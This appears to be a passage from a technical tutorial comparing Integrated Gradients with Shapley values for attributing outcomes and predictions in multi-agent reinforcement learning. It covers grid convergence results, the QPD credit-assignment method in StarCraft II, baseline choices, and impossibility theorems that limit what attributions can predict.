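The five-step version shows why it is important to check the sum. With gradients taken at the end of each step, A and B get 3.36 each and C gets −3.04. These add up to 3.68 instead of 6, a clear sign that five steps are too few. Taking the gradients in the middle of each step gives 4.32, 4.32 and −2.68, which add up to 5.96.

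Integrated Gradients gives Shapley values here only because of how $F$ fills in the space between whole coalitions. The function $(a + b - ab)(10 - 4c^2)$ has the same payoff as $F$ for all eight coalitions, but Integrated Gradients gives 4.67 for A and B and −3.33 for C. A neural network trained to predict the payoff from a list of the robots present could likewise match $F$ for every coalition but differ from it in between. A developer with such a network should therefore calculate Shapley values from its predictions for whole coalitions instead of its gradients.

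### Many small players

The two methods also converge as each player becomes a smaller part of the whole. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) studies models that predict physical processes, such as the flow of air around a cylinder. The input is a quantity measured at many points in space, and each point is a player. A finer grid has more players, so ordinary Shapley values depend on the grid. The paper proves that, for a smooth enough model, the Shapley value of a region converges to its Aumann-Shapley value as the grid becomes finer, and that this limit is an Integrated Gradients formula.

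They also measured how well the methods agree at a finite number of points. The table gives the median correlation with reference Shapley values, each estimated from 300,000 model evaluations. KernelSHAP is a standard sampling method that uses the least-squares problem from the previous section. It used 1,024 evaluations for the two smaller grids and 2,048 for the largest. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps.

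| Model and number of points | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional flow, 64 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One-dimensional flow, 256 | 0.997 | 0.946 |
| One-dimensional flow, 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.050 |
| Shallow water, 64 | 0.729 | 0.970 |
| Shallow water, 256 | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| Shallow water, 1,024 | 0.898 | 0.136 |

Integrated Gradients came much closer to the Shapley values than a method designed to estimate them when there were many players and little computation. Stiller and colleagues explain that the effects of different regions are nearly additive in most of their models, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ little. The result for shallow water with 64 points is an exception. The agreement does not rise steadily with the number of points, perhaps because the reference values are estimates that become noisier as the credit is divided among more players.

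A team of three robots is far from this limit. The result is more relevant to teams of thousands, in which no single agent makes much difference. One example is the Bluesky users whose activity an earlier study divided using a continuous method related to the Shapley value.

### Q-value Path Decomposition

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses Integrated Gradients to train teams of agents. Its method, QPD, starts from the kind of central critic that Shapley Counterfactual Credits later used, and applies Integrated Gradients to divide the critic's estimate of the team's return among the agents. Each agent's own network then learns to predict that agent's share.

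Most uses of Integrated Gradients draw a straight line to a baseline of zeros because nobody knows how the input came about. An episode does have a history, and Yang and colleagues use it as the path. The baseline is the end of the episode, where no return is left to earn. The path runs from there back to the current step through every recorded state, with straight lines between neighbouring steps. If $x_k$ contains all observations and actions at step $k$, and $X_i$ is the set of features that belong to agent $i$, the agent's credit at step $t$ is

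$$Q^i_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\ \sum_{j \in X_i} \text{IG}_j(x_{k+1} \to x_k),$$

where $T$ is the final step and the arrow runs from baseline to input. By completeness, the credits for one segment add up to the change in the critic's estimate over that segment. Over the whole path these changes add up to the estimate at step $t$, provided that the critic has learned to output zero at the end.

Yang and colleagues tested QPD in StarCraft II battles. The table shows average win rates (%) over 12 training runs. QMIX and QTRAN also learn a value for each agent but link these values to the team's value through fixed constraints.

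| Battle | QPD | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3, one unit type | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| 8 against 8, one unit type | 93 | 96 | 97 |
| 5 against 5, two unit types | 94 | 97 | 80 |
| 8 against 8, two unit types | 81 | 25 | 4 |
| 9 against 9, three unit types | 92 | 89 | 33 |
| 8 against 9, two unit types | 10 | 0 | 0 |

QPD was slightly behind in the easy battles but far ahead in one of the hard ones, where its agents learned to run around the enemy's front line and attack the units behind it. Training was unstable and win rates were low when the integral was approximated with very few steps between neighbouring states, but five steps worked about as well as 25. Yang and colleagues did not compare the recorded path with a straight line, or their credits with credits computed another way from the same critic, so the source of the advantage is uncertain. A year later, Shapley Counterfactual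 Credits reported a win rate of 72% for QPD in the nine-against-nine battle, 20 points lower than in the original paper.

These credits would be hard to use as explanations. The formula multiplies each gradient by the change in a feature, so a feature that stays the same throughout a segment gets no credit for that segment. If robot D holds a door open while robot E carries six parcels through, and D's observations and action remain constant, D gets no credit for those steps. If D can see E, it gets some credit, but only because its view changes. The credit for an action also depends on what happened later in the one recorded episode, so the same move in the same state can get an agent a different share because of an event twenty steps later.

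### What gradients require

Integrated Gradients requires a function with useful gradients. A policy network or a critic has them, but most simulators do not, so a developer can't use the method to attribute the number of parcels delivered to a robot's battery reading. In SVERL's terms, Integrated Gradients can explain an agent's behaviour if $F$ is the probability of an action, or a prediction if $F$ is the estimated return, but it can't directly explain outcomes. It has the same weakness as SHAP in the noughts-and-crosses example when applied to a value function.

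The multilinear extension has gradients even when the simulator has none, because each partial derivative is the difference between the expected payoffs with and without an agent. Estimating that difference takes rollouts, so using gradients saves no computation over ordinary sampling. Calculating a few dozen gradients of a critic takes little computation, but it explains what the critic has learned about the team, so the attributions will be wrong if the critic divides the return wrongly.

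Integrated Gradients also has trouble with outputs that change in jumps. Many trained agents take the action with the highest score, and a small change in the input usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. When Stiller and colleagues reduced their models' predictions to a yes-or-no decision, Integrated Gradients gave every point zero, while Shapley estimates still worked. A developer can avoid the problem by explaining the scores or probabilities from which the agent chooses.

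Discrete inputs also cause problems. A critic might receive the action "left" as $(1,0)$ and "right" as $(0,1)$. The line between them passes through $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is not an action, and the critic was never trained on it. This is true even if the robot turns left half the time, because each training input still encodes either "left" or "right".

The baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the stand-in for an absent agent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, but a robot's sensors may have no such reading. With a baseline of zero, a battery reading of zero always gets an attribution of zero, even if the empty battery is the only reason the robot stopped. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds that several inputs can give an output of zero, as with $x^3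 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. When there are several features, the attributions have the same total whichever of these baselines is used, but each feature's share can differ.

Liu and colleagues propose averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines, each containing a random coalition of the actual features. They tested this on two tiny grid worlds, with 12 and 20 possible moves as the players and the reward as the payoff. In all four settings, the method's ranking of the moves was closer to the true Shapley ranking than rankings from a zero, average or random baseline. They compared only the order of the moves, not the size of their values. The printed algorithm chooses coalition sizes in proportion to the weight of a single coalition, instead of giving every size the same chance. With 12 players, about 89% of its baselines would contain either no players or all but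 one.

### Inputs that never occur

Shapley values with a fixed baseline and Integrated Gradients both evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, but the inputs differ. For the two road signs from SVERL, the Shapley calculation pairs one sign's arrow with the other's distance, while the Integrated Gradients path includes a sign with a distance of 6 miles and an arrow halfway between left and right.

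Ward and colleagues argue that the straight line usually stays closer to real data. They tested this on 600 data points with two strongly correlated features, gradually adding up to 200 points scattered over the whole range and explaining points from the original data. At first, both methods divided the credit about equally between the features. With all 200 points added, the Shapley values made one feature up to six times as important as the other, while the straight-line attributions changed much less. The model consisted of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so they used their own extension of Integrated Gradients that handles jumps in the model's output.

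They interpret the result as evidence that the straight line is more robust. But the model also learned from the scattered points the true pattern outside the original data, where the two features have different effects, so some of the change in the Shapley values reflects what the model had learned. A developer who wants to know how a robot behaves in familiar situations may prefer the straight line, but checking unusual combinations of readings requires a method that includes them.

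### What an attribution cannot predict

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to infer how a model's output would change if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. For example, learning that an obstacle contributed 0.8 to the probability of braking may not help a developer predict whether the robot would brake harder if the obstacle were closer. The theorems cover every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and apply to any moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks.

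The proof treats the developer's question as a test between two hypotheses about the model near the current input, for example that a slightly higher reading raises the output or that it lowers it. The developer sees only the attributions and applies some rule to choose between the hypotheses. Sensitivity here means the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models for which the first hypothesis holds, and specificity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

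$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1 without looking at the model.

Two braking policies can receive the same attribution but respond differently to a small change in the reading. Both brake with probability 0 at the baseline reading of 0 and with probability 0.8 at the current reading of 2. At 2, the probability is increasing with the reading under one policy and decreasing under the other, where it peaked at 1.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 in both cases, so the attribution does not show whether a slightly higher reading would make the robot more or less likely to brake. Adding more features does not help if their effects are additive, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients then give each feature the change in probability it contributes relative to the baseline.

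Shapley values for agents have a similar limit. As the warehouse example showed, they do not predict what happens when a robot leaves the team.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for a typical robot. For a linear model, they reveal the direction of each effect. Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline reading were 1.9 instead of 0, the two braking policies would have attributions of opposite sign, because the comparison would cover only the region the developer is asking about.

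The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies even to a single attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite it as showing that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, which is a different claim. Disagreement is nevertheless common in practice. In an earlier comparison that they describe, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting how an attribution was computed. This would help readers compare two explanations of a robot, but it would not make either one a reliable forecast.

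*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends the criticism to the axioms. It shows formally that any methods satisfying the axioms behind Integrated Gradients tend to give similar attributions. Adding another such method may therefore provide little independent evidence.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit, in a proof checked in the language Lean. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (always placing one feature above the other). Averaging the attributions over many trained models restores equal credit, which leaves the two features tied.

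The same conflict could arise among agents. If two identical robots divide their work differently each time a team is trained, no fixed ranking can suit every team. Averaging over training runs would help a developer who wants to know what such robots usually contribute, but it would be a mistake when explaining one particular team, because it would hide a real difference between the robots.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether the robot would brake harder, a developer can raise the obstacle reading slightly and look at the new probability. This takes one evaluation of the policy, fewer than any attribution method needs. Questions about returns or absent agents require rollouts, but often only enough to compare two cases.

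Attributions are more useful when the developer does not yet know what to ask. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to inspect the network's design, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms and bonds.
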